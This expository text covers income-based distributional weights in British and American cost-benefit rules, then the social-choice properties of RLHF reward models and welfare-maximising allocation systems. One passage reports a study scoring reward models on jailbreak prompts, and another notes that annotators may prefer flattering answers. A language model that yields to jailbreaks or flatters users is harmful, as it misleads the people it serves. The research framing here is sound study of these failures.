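Officials who assess road schemes or safety rules usually measure gains in money rather than life satisfaction, so they have to decide whether a pound counts equally whoever receives it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts it equally, but some governments let officials multiply each group's gains and losses by a weight that falls as the group's income rises. These weights express Pigou's argument for transfers from rich to poor as a formula.

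### From utility to a weight

Suppose everyone has the same utility function, with the power form that Layard, Mayraz and Nickell fitted to satisfaction scores. If we write e for their ρ, an extra pound adds approximately y^(−e) to the utility of someone with income y. Economists call e the elasticity of marginal utility. If a person's income rises by 1 per cent, the value of an extra pound to them falls by about e per cent.

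For someone on a reference income m, usually the national median, an extra pound adds m^(−e). The weight is the ratio of the two:

weight = y^(−e)/m^(−e) = (m/y)^e.

With e at 1.3, a pound counts as £2.46 for someone on half the reference income and £0.41 for someone on twice the reference income. The sum of the weighted gains and losses approximates the change in total utility, measured in pounds to a person on the reference income. The approximation is accurate only if each gain is small compared with the recipient's income, because the weight falls as their income rises.

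Consider a bus service that costs £1,000,000 a year. Its passengers have half the median income and value it at £600,000. Without weights it fails, whoever pays for it. With weights, the result depends on who pays:

| Who pays | Unweighted result | Weighted benefit | Weighted cost | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on the median income | −£400,000 | £1,477,000 | £1,000,000 | +£477,000 |
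| People on twice the median | −£400,000 | £1,477,000 | £406,000 | +£1,071,000 |
| People on half the median | −£400,000 | £1,477,000 | £2,462,000 | −£985,000 |

If people on the median income pay, the service passes whenever e is above about 0.74.

This is a utilitarian sum, because the weights reflect only how much utility a pound buys. *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025) argues for weights on the grounds that they count everyone's welfare equally. A prioritarian would give the passengers still more weight.

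### The British and American rules

The British and American governments have published almost the same formula. The British version is in HM Treasury's 2026 *Green Book*. The American version appeared in the 2023 *Circular A-4*, the guide to regulatory analysis from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations for the White House.

| | Green Book (2026) | Circular A-4 (2023) |
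|---|---|---|
| Elasticity e | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Weight at half the median income | 2.46 | 2.64 |
| Weight at twice the median income | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Income measure | Household income, adjusted for the size and make-up of the household | Income after taxes and benefits, with household size left to the agency |
| Are weights compulsory? | No | No |
| Presentation | Weighted and unweighted results together | Either can be the main estimate, but agencies should also show the unweighted one |

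The Treasury has used a different elasticity when comparing people at different times. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* puts it at 1.0, while citing estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. It is hard to see why the value of a pound should fall more slowly with income when the richer person lives in the future.

OMB explained its choice of 1.4 in a published response to public comments. It started with 1,711 British and American estimates that the economists Daniel Acland and David Greenberg had collected from 158 studies. After removing duplicates, OMB kept four kinds of evidence: how people spread their spending over time, how they respond to risk, how their satisfaction varies with income, and estimates of the Frisch elasticity. It added three estimates of how much more people pay for safety as their incomes rise. The result was 1.37, which OMB rounded to 1.4. Acland and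 Greenberg's main estimate was 1.6, and their estimate from studies of individuals or households rather than whole economies was 1.8. At 1.8, the weight for someone on half the median income would be 3.48 instead of 2.64.

OMB argued that all these methods should give roughly the same number, "given various assumptions". One is the disputed link in Harsanyi's theorem between attitudes to risk and amounts of well-being. Averaging over many studies reduces random error, but it cannot separate a dislike of risk from the diminishing value of money.

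OMB exempted a large class of benefits, reductions in the risk of death, from the weights. Suppose people on the median income would each pay $1,200 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Ten thousand of them would together pay $12 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use a figure of this kind, called the value of a statistical life, for rich and poor alike. If willingness to pay for safety has an income elasticity of 1.4, someone on half the median income would pay only about $455, and her weight of 2.64 would bring this back to $1,200. A uniform value therefore already includes the weight, so applying the weight again would be double counting. The match is exact only if the income elasticity equals e, the elasticity used to set the weights. OMB's calculations suggest that the two differ, because leaving out the evidence on safety raises its estimate of e from 1.37 to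 1.50.

### Finding out who gains

To apply the formula, analysts must know whose income changes, which can be hard to establish. A manufacturer may pass the cost of a new rule on to customers through higher prices or to workers through lower wages. Benefits can also pass from one group to another. *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026), a Department for Transport report by the consultancy Systra and the Institute for Transport Studies, reviews a method for weighting transport benefits and considers how they pass into other markets. If the bus service pushes up local rents, for example, half of its £600,000 benefit might go to landlords on twice the median income. The weighted benefit would then fall from £1,477,000 to about £861,000, and the service would fail the cost-benefit test if people on the median income paid for it.

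Making weights optional also lets officials use them selectively. The UK housing ministry, MHCLG, considers weights most relevant to policies that help people on low incomes relatively more. But they matter just as much when a policy harms those people, because weighting makes their losses count for more. Some commenters on the American draft warned that agencies would analyse the effects on poor households only when the results suited them. OMB replied that the necessary data are often missing and that a general requirement would waste effort. That is a fair reason not to require weights everywhere, but a government could still require agencies to use them consistently when they have the data.

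### The American rule after January 2025

The American weights lasted little more than a year. On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order instructing OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version. Dudley (2025), in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, dates the rescission to February. On 8 April, OMB director Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, also replaced the 2023 edition of a companion circular on federal programmes, which had used the same weights, with the 1992 edition.

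Under the reinstated Circular A-4, agencies count every dollar equally in the main total and describe separately how costs and benefits are distributed. The exception is the value of a statistical life, for which agencies have long used one figure for people of all incomes. In OMB's view, the 2003 circular implicitly endorsed this practice. American analysts therefore still give extra weight to the poor when they value the lives a rule saves.

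### The compensation test

The usual defence of counting every dollar equally is the compensation test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. In Kaldor's version, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. In Hicks's version, it is an improvement if the losers could not profitably bribe the winners to give it up. Neither version requires anyone to actually make these payments.

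Suppose the bus service exists, people on twice the median income pay for it, and the government is thinking of closing it. The taxpayers would save £1,000,000 and the passengers would lose £600,000. The taxpayers could compensate the passengers and keep £400,000, so the closure passes. The Pareto principle would support the closure if the taxpayers actually paid that compensation, without any comparison between people. If they keep the money, the passengers are worse off, and with e at 1.3 the weighted result is a loss of £1,071,000.

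The test's result can also depend on the starting point. The passengers might pay at most £600,000 to have the service but accept no less than £1,100,000 to give it up. Then closing the service fails the test, but so would introducing it if it did not yet exist. In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change and its reversal can also both pass.

Leaving out weights does not avoid comparing people, because adding up money also implies a social welfare function. If aᵢ is the weight on person i's utility, a small change in incomes changes social welfare by approximately

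a₁u′(y₁)Δy₁ + … + aₙu′(yₙ)Δyₙ,

where Δyᵢ is the change in person i's income. This is proportional to the plain sum of money only if aᵢu′(yᵢ) is the same for everyone. Since u′(y) is y^(−e), aᵢ must be proportional to yᵢ^e. With e at 1.3, a unit of utility then counts about six times as much for someone on twice the median income as for someone on half of it. One can avoid this conclusion by supposing that e is zero, so that an extra pound is worth the same to a homeless person and a billionaire, but hardly anyone believes that.

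Equal weights on money would be reasonable if the government had already used costless transfers to achieve the best distribution of income, because a further pound would then be equally valuable whoever received it. Hicks suggested another defence, that most people would gain more than they lost over many projects. But richer people can usually offer more money for what they want, so an unweighted analysis may favour them repeatedly. Geoffrey Heal, Noah Kaufman and Antony Millner, economists who commented on the draft circular, added that nobody can realistically expect compensation for harms in the distant future.

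The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center (2023) objected that weights hide a value judgement in the numbers. OMB replied that estimating welfare is descriptive, and that any such estimate, weighted or not, becomes a value judgement when officials base a decision on it. OMB is right that unweighted totals are no more neutral. But the weights still rest on Pigou's premise that people have similar capacities for welfare, which studies of risk or saving cannot confirm. OMB treats this premise as the sensible default. Acland defends it by pointing out that it only has to hold on average for each income group, which is more plausible than saying any two people are alike.

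### Wasteful transfers and the tax system

The economist Arnold Harberger proposed in 1971 that analysts add up costs and benefits regardless of who receives them. In 1978 he objected that income weights can justify extremely wasteful projects. Under the American formula of 2023, if the median household income is $75,000, a household on $1 million has a weight of 0.027 and one on $25,000 has a weight of 4.66. Taking a dollar from the first would then count as a net benefit even if little more than half a cent reached the second. Harberger and the other past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis wrote to OMB to oppose the weights, while economists including David Autor and William Nordhaus supported them.

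The bus service wastes money in the same way, though much less of it. It costs taxpayers £1,000,000 and is worth £600,000 to the passengers. Suppose the government instead took £800,000 from the same taxpayers and gave it to the passengers in cash. If the transfer cost nothing to make, both groups would be £200,000 better off than with the buses. This is why Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1979 that governments should redistribute through taxes and choose other programmes without income weights.

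Taxes and cash benefits can discourage work, but Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that other ways of redistributing income have the same effect. If a worker loses a service worth £600 when her pay rises, she has as much reason to turn down the rise as if her tax rose by £600. So if a programme redistributes as much as the tax system would, it discourages work just as much, and any waste in the programme is an additional loss.

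Their argument assumes that the government will actually make the transfer. An agency that writes safety rules cannot change the income tax, and the legislature may not want to. If the only choice is between the bus service and nothing, the service should not be rejected just because cash would be better. The argument is also weaker if the people who would benefit have something in common besides low income, such as living in a town without a railway, since an income tax cannot single them out.

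When two projects help the same people, weighting still ranks the efficient one above the wasteful one. With e at 1.3, giving the passengers the whole £1,000,000 in cash has a weighted benefit of £2,462,000, compared with £1,477,000 for the buses, so cash ranks first if an official includes it among the options. Harberger's objection is strongest against analysts who leave out the cash option or ignore the effects of redistribution on work. The 2023 circular was weak on the second point, because OMB told agencies that they should generally leave out the cost of raising taxes when they analysed spending programmes. Analysts could estimate that cost from evidence on how reported income responds to tax rates.

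### Weights inferred from taxes

In 2020 the economist Nathaniel Hendren combined the compensation test with the cost of redistribution. He asked which weights would make the existing American income tax the best one available. His method starts with a small tax cut worth $1 to people in a narrow range of incomes. The cut would cost the government $1 if nobody changed their behaviour, but some people will earn more or less because of it, which changes how much tax they pay. The full cost, including this change, is the implied weight on a dollar for people in that range, because lawmakers who valued the gain at more or less than its cost would want to change the tax schedule.

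For example, giving low earners a dollar might cost the government $1.20, because some people earn less to qualify. A tax cut worth a dollar to high earners might cost only $0.60, because they respond by earning more and pay tax on the extra income. The implied weight on low earners would then be twice the weight on high earners. Using the whole country's income tax returns for 2012, Hendren estimated that the ratio was roughly between 1.5 and 2.

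He interprets these weights as a compensation test in which compensation has to go through the real tax system. Suppose the rich pay £1,000,000 for the bus service, which is worth £600,000 to the passengers, and the tax system has a ratio of 2. Giving the passengers £600,000 through the tax system would cost the rich £1,200,000, so the buses are the cheaper way to help. With a ratio of 1.5, it would cost £900,000 and cash would be better. Neither conclusion depends on how much the passengers' welfare matters, because both options help them equally.

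The inferred weights are poor evidence about utility, however. With e at 1.3, a pound counts about 15 times as much for someone on half the median income as for someone on four times the median, far more than Hendren's ratio. Marginal utility may fall more slowly than surveys suggest, but lawmakers may also believe that people deserve what they earn, overestimate how much taxes discourage work, or listen more to the rich than to the poor. Each explanation is consistent with the same tax schedule, so we cannot infer from the schedule which one is right.

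Another method does try to derive e itself from taxes. It assumes that lawmakers want everyone to lose the same amount of utility by paying tax, which with constant elasticity implies

e = ln(1 − marginal tax rate)/ln(1 − average tax rate).

If someone pays 20 per cent of her income in tax and 30 per cent of any extra income, the estimate of e is 1.60. If the legislature cuts the rate on extra income to 25 per cent and leaves her total bill unchanged, the estimate falls to 1.29, even though nobody values money differently. OMB excluded estimates based on tax rates because they rest on a view about how taxes should be set. Including them would have raised its figure only from 1.37 to 1.39, but a government that used them would be justifying its weights by its own earlier tax decisions.

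## Language models trained on many people's comparisons

Companies that train language models on human feedback combine the preferences of many people, but they rarely choose a rule for doing so. The rule comes from the statistical method they use to learn from people's choices. Officials who use income weights, by contrast, have to write them down.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on many people's comparisons of its outputs. All of the leading laboratories use it, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). In this section, utility is a number for how strongly a person prefers one output to another. This number may not reflect well-being, since people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a useful one.

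### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers start with a language model that can already write fluent text, and then take three steps:

1. They generate two outputs for the same prompt and ask a person, called an annotator, which one is better. They repeat this with many prompts and many annotators.
2. They fit a reward model, which gives every output a score r, so that the scores predict the annotators' choices as well as possible.
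3. They adjust the language model so that its outputs get high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula:

probability of choosing y over y′ = 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))).

If the two scores are equal, the probability that y is chosen is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if y's score is higher by 1, 88 per cent if it is higher by 2, and 99.97 per cent if it is higher by 8. The curve is nearly straight for small gaps and flattens out for large ones. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most likely.

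The penalty in the third step keeps the model from producing strange text that scores well. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal model's probability for each output is the starting probability multiplied by e^(r/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A weak penalty therefore turns a small advantage in score into a large advantage in probability. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model but has the same ideal result.

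### One score for people who disagree

The Bradley-Terry formula treats annotators as noisy judges of a single true score. If they want different things, the fitted score is a compromise between them. With unlimited data and a free choice of score for each output, the fitted scores rank outputs by their Borda count, which is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers an output to a randomly drawn alternative. This follows from a finding in the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied that finding to RLHF.

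The proof in Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, is short. Let P(y, z) be the share of people who choose y over z, and let D(z) be the chance of drawing z for a comparison. If the scores fit the data as well as possible, a tiny change in r(y) cannot improve the fit. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ D(z) P(y, z) = Σ D(z) × 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))),

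where both sums run over all outputs z. The left side is y's Borda count, and the right side is the average win rate that the scores predict for y. The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every output, so an output with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank output A above B and B above C, while the other 40 per cent rank B above C and C above A. Each annotator chooses the output they rank higher, and they see each pair equally often.

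| Pair | Actual share choosing the first | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted scores predict the wrong win rate for every pair, but the right average win rate for each output. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, B wins 70 per cent and C wins 20 per cent. The scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, so B comes first even though most people prefer A to B. If the starting model produces the three outputs equally often and λ is 1, the trained model produces B 51 per cent of the time and A 38 per cent. If λ is 0.1, it produces B 95 per cent of the time and A about 5 per cent.

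B may well be the better choice here, because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours broadly acceptable outputs over divisive ones, and that its critics think this rewards blandness.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that Borda count is an average of percentiles. With three outputs, each person's favourite counts as 1, her second choice as 0.5 and her last choice as 0. B's average is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7, the same as its win rate. So if people choose consistently, RLHF does add up utilities. But it assigns those utilities by spacing each person's ranking evenly, as statisticians do with grades of health, so a step in the ranking counts the same whether the person cares about it a lot or hardly at all.

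Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Most comparisons therefore favour outputs that don't mention the grants, and the chatbot learns to leave them out. This slightly improves the advice for the majority, but some of the other students may never find out how they could afford college. A sum of utilities could favour mentioning the grants. But Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous, which is a milder form of Nozick's utility monster objection.

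### What else affects the ranking

If developers left C out of the example, A would beat B by 60 per cent to 40. Adding C, which everyone considers worse than B, puts B first. Borda count therefore violates Arrow's independence condition, and the result depends on which outputs annotators see. If A and B are equally common, A scores higher as long as C makes up less than a fifth of the outputs drawn for comparison.

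This matters for language models because they can word the same answer in many ways. If C is an answer with many paraphrases, it will turn up more often, which can change the ranking of A and B even though what people want hasn't changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang that gives an output less weight if the sample contains many similar ones. Using this correction requires someone to decide how to measure similarity.

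Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 per cent who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall from 70 to 40 per cent, C's would rise to 50 per cent, and A would come first with 60 per cent.

Developers can unintentionally change the rule when they clean the data. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments replace a split vote on a pair of outputs with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. The fitted scores then rank outputs by how many majority contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. In the example, A wins both of its contests and comes first. The cleaning removes apparent noise, but also the information that B's victory over C was unanimous and A's victories were not.

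### Why choices do not reveal total welfare

The college example assumed that people always choose the output they prefer, so their choices don't show how much they prefer it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people with stronger preferences choose more consistently. But even if the formula describes each person's choices correctly, with her own utilities in place of the fitted scores, the pooled choices don't determine the total of their utilities.

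Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer y to y′ by 2 units and 40 per cent prefer y′ to y by 8. On average, y′ is better by 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 2 = 2 units. But people in the first group choose y 88 per cent of the time, and people in the second almost never do, so y wins about 53 per cent of the comparisons. The second group's preference is four times as strong, but their choices are not much more consistent, because the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger.

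| Population | Average advantage of y′ over y | Share of comparisons y wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60% prefer y by 2, 40% prefer y′ by 8 | 2.0 | 53% |
| 60% prefer y by 1, 40% prefer y′ by 5 | 1.4 | 44% |
| Everyone prefers y by 0.115 | −0.115 | 53% |

In the second population, y′ wins 56 per cent of the comparisons and also has the larger total, so the choices rank the two correctly. The first and third populations produce the same choices, although y has the larger total in one and y′ in the other. More data of this kind would not distinguish these two populations.

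Halpern and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the curve that relates the difference in utility to the chance of choosing y. If the curve were a straight line, the average chance would depend only on the average difference, and the output with the larger total utility would always win more comparisons. With any other curve, two populations can make the same choices and have different totals.

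Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, the fitted scores do rank outputs by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every output. This assumption about deviations might hold if annotators differ only in small quirks of taste. It fails in the college example, where opinions vary much more about the grants than about other advice.

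Knowing who made each choice would help. If the formula holds for Ann, many repeated comparisons would reveal her utilities except for their zero point, which doesn't affect how a sum ranks the options. But developers usually pool the comparisons without names, and an annotator may see a given pair only once.

Even if the data included names, the common unit would come from an assumption about errors. Suppose Ann chooses her preferred output 99 per cent of the time and Bob 73 per cent. The formula gives Ann a gap of 4.6 units and Bob a gap of 1, but Ann's gap may be larger only because she reads more carefully. Edgeworth's idea of counting noticeable steps of pleasure favours people with finer perception in the same way.

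### How much welfare can be lost

A method that can't always find the best output may still find one that is nearly as good. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the possible loss by a method's distortion, which is the largest possible ratio of the best attainable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half of the best attainable average utility.

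They assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a user chooses x over y with probability 1/(1 + e^−β(u(x) − u(y))). They also assume that β is the same for everyone, which makes different people's utilities comparable. If a user would choose her least preferred output over her favourite 1 per cent of the time, β is about 4.6. They consider one prompt at a time and an unlimited number of comparisons.

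Users' errors can help the option with the higher average utility win. Suppose 51 per cent of users value y at 0.001 and y′ at 0, while 49 per cent value y′ at 1 and y at 0. If everyone always chose what they preferred, y would win, although its average utility is almost a thousand times smaller than that of y′. With a β of 4.6, the first group chooses almost at random, and y′ wins 74 per cent of the comparisons.

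Some loss remains unavoidable. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

when there are many outputs. For a β of 4.6, this is 2.34. To see why, suppose 18.7 per cent of users value one special output at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special output at 0 and all others at 0.1. The special output's average utility is 0.187, compared with 0.081 for each of the others. Yet every output wins half of its comparisons against every other, so the data look like coin tosses and no method can do better than guess. The ratio is 2.3, and it approaches 2.34 if the 0.1 becomes smaller and the groups are adjusted to match.

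If the penalty for drifting is removed, RLHF picks the output with the highest Borda count. Its distortion is then above 2.34 and at most the square of that number, 5.5. With the penalty, Gölz and colleagues found that the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Their construction has three outputs, and a version of it with a β of 4.6 looks like this:

| Output | Utility for 96% of users | Utility for 4% of users | Average utility | Share of comparisons won against c |
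|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 4.4% |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | – |

Suppose 98 per cent of the outputs drawn for comparison are c. The scores of a and b then depend almost entirely on how often they beat c, so b gets the higher score, even though a beats b in 69 per cent of direct comparisons. This is harmless if the trained model can produce c. But if the starting model almost never produces c, and training has to keep the model close to its old behaviour, the choice is in practice between a and b. RLHF then leads to b, for an average utility of 0.04 instead of 0.19.

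The example depends on a large mismatch between the outputs that people compared and the outputs the model would produce. In the follow-up paper *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues studied a version of RLHF that caps the scores and concluded that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. Without the mismatch, the distortion is within a constant factor of the best any method can guarantee. This result is much more favorable to RLHF than the earlier one, and it gives developers a reason to collect comparisons of outputs from the model they are about to train instead of reusing comparisons of another model's outputs.

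The same analysis applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to users' choices between anonymous answers. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model may not have the highest average utility. They are also concerned that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, because the scores depend on which models are compared with each other.

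### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposed a method that doesn't use a score. It treats training as a game between two versions of the language model. Each produces an output, and the version whose output people are more likely to prefer wins. The goal is to find the Nash equilibrium, a version that wins at least half the time on average against any opponent.

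In the earlier example with three outputs, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons against either of the other two, so a model trained this way always produces A. Sometimes no output beats all the others. If a third of people rank A above B above C, a third rank B above C above A, and a third rank C above A above B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. At equilibrium, the model produces each output a third of the time.

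Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning guarantees the lowest distortion any method can when each user makes one comparison. For a β of 4.6, that distortion is 2.34. If two outputs have utilities u and v between 0 and 1, the chance that a user chooses the first over the second is at most 0.5 + 1.15u − 0.49v. This bound is linear, so it also holds for averages across users and outputs. Let V be the average utility of the Nash version and V* that of the best possible version. The Nash version wins at least half the time against the best version, so 1.15V − 0.49V* can't be negative, and V is at least 43 per cent of V*. The guarantee holds however developers sample the comparisons and however closely the model has to stay to its starting point, as long as the best version has to stay equally close.

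This is a guarantee about the worst case, and RLHF may do better in a particular case. In the example, B has the larger total if the people who prefer A hardly care and the others care a great deal. Nash learning doesn't recover the missing information about intensity either. When there are only two outputs, both methods favour whichever wins more comparisons, so both favour y in the population where 60 per cent prefer it by 2 units and 40 per cent prefer y′ by 8.

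### Reversing a unanimous preference

So far, every output could have its own score. A real reward model has to score outputs that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of the features. It proves that such a model can rank one output above another even if every annotator prefers the second. This violates the Pareto principle, which Borda count satisfies.

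Suppose the reward model uses only two features, detail and warmth. For 70 per cent of annotators, an output's utility is its detail plus twice its warmth. The other 30 per cent care only about detail, and want less of it.

| Output | Detail | Warmth | Utility for 70% | Utility for 30% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 200 | 100 | 400 | −200 | 1.07 |
| b | 100 | 100 | 300 | −100 | 0.66 |
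| c | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.0041 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.0025 |

Everyone prefers d to c. But if all annotators compare every pair and always choose the output they prefer, the best-fitting weights are about 0.0041 per point of detail and 0.0025 per point of warmth, so c gets the higher score. The weights mostly reflect the comparisons that involve a and b, because the differences there are large. Outputs c and d differ by only one point on each feature, so misordering them hardly worsens the fit. If each output had its own score, the model could correct the order of c and d without affecting anything else.

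The proof by Ge and colleagues uses six outputs and covers a wide class of fitting methods besides Bradley-Terry. According to Halpern and colleagues, *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the result to richer reward models. Replacing split votes with the majority's choice doesn't solve the problem, because a rule that uses only majorities treats a unanimous preference the same as a narrow majority. Ge and colleagues therefore propose a rule that chooses among the rankings consistent with every unanimous preference, placing the outputs that win the most majority contests as high as possible.

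In the example, most annotators are nearly indifferent between the two reversed alternatives, so the mistake reduces welfare only slightly. The theorem is still a useful warning that a guarantee proved for free scores may not hold for a real reward model.

### Evidence from trained models

Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. The distortion bounds also describe the worst possible population and don't indicate how often real users resemble it. Experiments on trained models address narrower questions.

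Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest output, and in the other half the less harmful one. They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Comparisons used for training | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with annotators about helpfulness |
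|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, scoring by the low end of a range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The conflict here is between two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people, but it affects the fit in the same way, because the reward model receives no information about which instructions an annotator had. The last row shows a method that estimates a range of scores for each output and judges the output by the bottom of that range. This gives more influence to whoever likes the output least, as maximin does. The method nearly halved the failures on jailbreaks and lowered agreement about helpfulness by only two percentage points. These figures describe reward models in a laboratory, not chatbots in use.

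Other experiments test training methods. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* tested its method on text summarization, and *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applied a more stable form of it to large language models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that violates unanimous and majority preferences less often than a linear Bradley-Terry model, on both real and artificial data. None of these results shows how much utility people would gain from changing methods.

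To measure a deployed chatbot's distortion, researchers would need to know how much its users gain from different answers, which they can't learn from the usual training data. They could get some of this information by asking each person for two comparisons instead of one, or by recording how long each person takes to choose.

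## AI systems built to maximise a stated welfare function

Some designers choose a social welfare function first and then build a system to maximise it. Critics can argue with that choice directly, but the designers still need a number for each person's utility, which in this section again means how strongly the person prefers one decision to another. The people who supply these numbers are often not the people the decisions affect. For example, a survey respondent loses utility if a kidney goes to a patient they would not have chosen, even though their own health is unchanged.

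Hall and colleagues recommend that engineers first model each person's gains or losses, then decide which comparisons between people they can justify, then fix details such as weights for household size, and finally publish these choices along with the result. They warn against maximising an index of equality instead. If two people lose 1 and 2 under one plan and 3 each under another, the second plan scores better on the Gini index, although it leaves both people worse off.

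Automated systems often make the same kind of decision repeatedly, which lets them correct unfairness as it arises. A grid operator who cuts the output of Ann's solar panels on Monday can measure her loss and cut Bob's on Tuesday. The designer then has to decide whether the welfare function applies to each day separately or to the week as a whole.

### Impact space

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study systems that repeatedly choose between two options. They describe each option by its features and assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of those features, with weights that vary between people.

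Suppose a system allocates kidneys and faces two kinds of choice equally often. In the hard choice, Paul would gain 4 more years of life than Quinn but has waited 2 years less. In the easy choice, Rosa would gain 1 more year than Sam, and both have waited equally long. Ann gives 2 points to each year of life gained and 1 point to each year of waiting. Bob gives 1 point to each year of life gained and 3 points to each year of waiting. Ann prefers Paul to Quinn by 2 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 6 points, while Bob prefers Quinn by 2 points. Both prefer Rosa to Sam, Ann by 2 points and Bob by 1.

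Wojtowicz and colleagues set the zero of welfare at what people would get if the system tossed a coin for every choice. If it always picks Paul and Rosa instead, then over 100 choices the recipients gain a total of 125 more years of life than under coin tosses, and have waited a total of 50 fewer years. These two numbers are the system's impact, and they are all one needs to calculate anyone's welfare. Ann's is 2 × 125 − 50 = 200, and Bob's is 125 − 3 × 50 = −25.

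In general, the impact is

ψ = average of α(p − ½),

where α is the list of differences in features between the two options and p is the chance that the system picks the first. To find a person's welfare, one multiplies each entry of ψ by her weight for that feature and adds the results.

This simplifies the designer's problem because welfare is a linear function of the impact. It is a more complicated function of the model's parameters, which affect p through the nonlinear Bradley-Terry formula. The possible impacts also form a convex shape with flat sides, so any mixture of two possible impacts is possible too. Finding the impact that gives the largest weighted sum of welfare is therefore a linear programming problem, which computers solve routinely.

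The designer can then find a model that produces the chosen impact. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exactly one set of parameters produces each impact inside the shape, apart from differences that never affect these choices. No model can exactly produce an impact on the edge, such as always picking Paul and Rosa, but larger and larger parameter values can bring a model closer to it.

### Limits on harm

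Maximising the total leaves Bob worse off than coin tosses would. A designer can prevent this by requiring that nobody's welfare fall below some floor. Welfare is a linear function of the impact, so each floor cuts off part of the shape with another flat side, and the problem remains a linear program. The table compares this rule with the others for the kidney example. Rosa always gets the kidney in the easy choice, because both Ann and Bob prefer her.

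| Rule | Chance of picking Paul in the hard choice | Ann's welfare per 100 choices | Bob's welfare per 100 choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 100% | 200 | −25 | 175 |
| Largest total with nobody below 0 | 75% | 125 | 0 | 125 |
| Largest product | 54% | 62.5 | 20.8 | 83.3 |
| Maximin | 44% | 31.25 | 31.25 | 62.5 |

A model can match the second row almost exactly with weights that are neither Ann's nor Bob's. If it gives 4.6 points to a year of life and 8.65 to a year of waiting, it picks Paul 75 per cent of the time and Rosa 99 per cent of the time.

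Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that floors work by giving extra weight to the people they protect. Here Bob counts three times as much as Ann, exactly enough to make the hard choice a tie. Each further point for Bob then means three fewer for Ann. Designers can use this to see how much other people would lose under a floor before anyone commits to it.

The floor can be set below or above zero. One option lets each person lose at most 5 per cent of the most they could gain if the system served only them. Bob could gain at most 75, so his floor would be −3.75. Another option sets the floor at the highest level that everyone can reach at once, here 31.25, which turns the rule into maximin. A rule based on "public spirit" lets people lose more if others gain enough. If each person should accept a loss of 1 point for every 3 points that the average person gains, Bob's loss of 25 is acceptable,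 because the average gain is 87.5.

A designer can also set a floor on a group's total welfare. This protection is weaker because one member's gain can offset another's loss.

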